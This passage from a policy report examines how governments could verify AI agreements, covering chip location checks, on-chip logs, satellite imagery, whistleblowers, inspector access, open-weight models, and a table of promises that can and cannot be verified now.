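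*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data passing between a whole cluster and the outside world without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors could compare this record with the declared work, but the method does not address undeclared chips.

### Mechanisms built into chips

A chip can help prove its location by replying to servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server receives a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster. But each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts the key can answer from another machine while the chip is elsewhere.

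Chips could also keep a protected log of their work or run only with a valid licence. According to Baker and colleagues, security features inside the chip could give inspectors the clearest view of its activity. However, these features would require the United States and China to trust each other's suppliers. Each government would have reason to suspect a hidden switch in the other country's chips, such as those from Nvidia or Huawei. Baker and colleagues recommend that any mechanism able to shut chips down require approval from several parties.

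Separate devices attached to existing chips may be easier for both sides to accept, since each could examine them. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. The AI Futures Project expects its monitoring equipment to take one to two years. Baker and colleagues warn that states will probably be able to get around these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, so a treaty signed in 2027 could not rely on them at first.

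### Satellites, intelligence and whistleblowers

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, and independent images can confirm or contradict its declarations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that existing lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy. Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to identify sites holding about 15% of leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

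Deliberate concealment makes the search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A government might build underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would give an underwater site away, a question it says nobody had seriously investigated. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages or recruit insiders, but they may be unable to show their evidence to other members without revealing how they got it.

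MIRI thinks that a large secret network would almost certainly be discovered. Its draft treaty would require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A violator could still link thousands of smaller groups over the internet, so MIRI added a limit on each group's total memory. According to MIRI's simulation, this nearly doubles the violator's costs and forces it to use five times as many groups. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of places, and any of them could report the network. MIRI is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten largely because it assumes that governments have already found nearly all existing chips. Its simulation also extrapolates from much smaller experiments.

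Whistleblowers can reveal violations that no sensor would detect, such as a false training record. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%, compared with 18% for 20 employees. Smaller sites are therefore harder to detect through whistleblowers, just as they are by satellite. The 1% figure is invented for illustration. A government that threatens employees' families could push the real chance close to zero, while rewards and asylum abroad could raise it.

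### Whether governments would admit inspectors

Neither Washington nor Beijing would probably let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories. Trump rejects international control of AI, and China has little reason to show its computing to a country that is trying to restrict its chip supply. But the Cold War shows that rivals may accept inspectors for narrow purposes. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check from a distance.

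The two countries later found ways to verify more intrusive commitments. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts developed equipment that told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons, and points out that no comparable instrument exists for detecting a harmful AI system in advance. That is a strong objection to a treaty banning dangerous models, but it matters less for one limiting chips, which inspectors can count.

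Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for missiles in silos, because the same data centre may serve a chatbot, a bank and an intelligence agency. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, which makes the other side less certain, and its politicians then demand even more access. He wants monitoring that lets the inspected country check exactly what inspectors collected and kept, but accepts that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state. Secrets revealed by inspections also remain exposed if the agreement ends, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, did in 2026.

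Governments are therefore more likely to accept inspectors at declared commercial data centres than at military sites or inside laboratories. Inspections could begin with cameras and chip counts, which reveal much less than training code does. Even this looks unlikely in the next year or two, but it can't be ruled out later.

### Whether open-weight models are beyond any check

This objection is mostly right about models that developers have already released. To monitor how people use a model, inspectors would have to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a few guarded data centres, but that is impossible once the public has them. Limits on chips do not help much either. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold a one-terabyte model such as Kimi K2. Even MIRI's very strict treaty would allow 16 H100s without registration.

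Some large-scale misuse would still leave traces. A criminal who wanted to run thousands of copies of an AI model at once would probably have to rent chips, and governments could require cloud companies to check their largest customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* classifies audits of cloud computing as novel, so this check needs more testing.

Promises about future releases are much easier to verify. If DeepSeek promised not to publish a model's weights, anyone could check whether they had appeared on Hugging Face. If it promised to publish only after testing, the testing institute could record a digital fingerprint of the file it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the file DeepSeek released. Neither check would detect theft or a private transfer to an ally.

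### Promises that governments can verify now

| Promise | Can other governments verify it now? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Whether the company follows it |
| Do not release a model's weights publicly | Yes | Theft and private transfers |
| Test an open-weight model before release | Yes, if an outside institute tests it | Quality of the tests |
| Declare every AI site above 10 MW | Mostly | Deliberately hidden sites |
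| Keep declared chips at declared sites | Yes, if inspectors have access | Chips left off the list |
| Train nothing above 10^26 FLOP on declared chips | Partly | Secure ways to check workloads |
| Train nothing above 10^24 FLOP anywhere | No | Small hidden sites |
| Wait before using a new model for AI research | No, except through insiders | Use inside the company leaves little outside trace |
| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | No | Military secrecy and vague terms |

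The last promise resembles the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*. The waiting period in Amodei's plan could work sooner as American law than as part of a treaty, because an American regulator could put evaluators inside the companies.

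Governments could prepare better checks before they agree on any limits. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is advancing much too fast for that timetable, so Daley recommends short rounds of joint testing that governments can revise. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the company is already building verification tools but needs companies and governments to decide which claims to check first. Some tools can check only one kind of claim, so a late decision could leave negotiators with equipment for the wrong rule.
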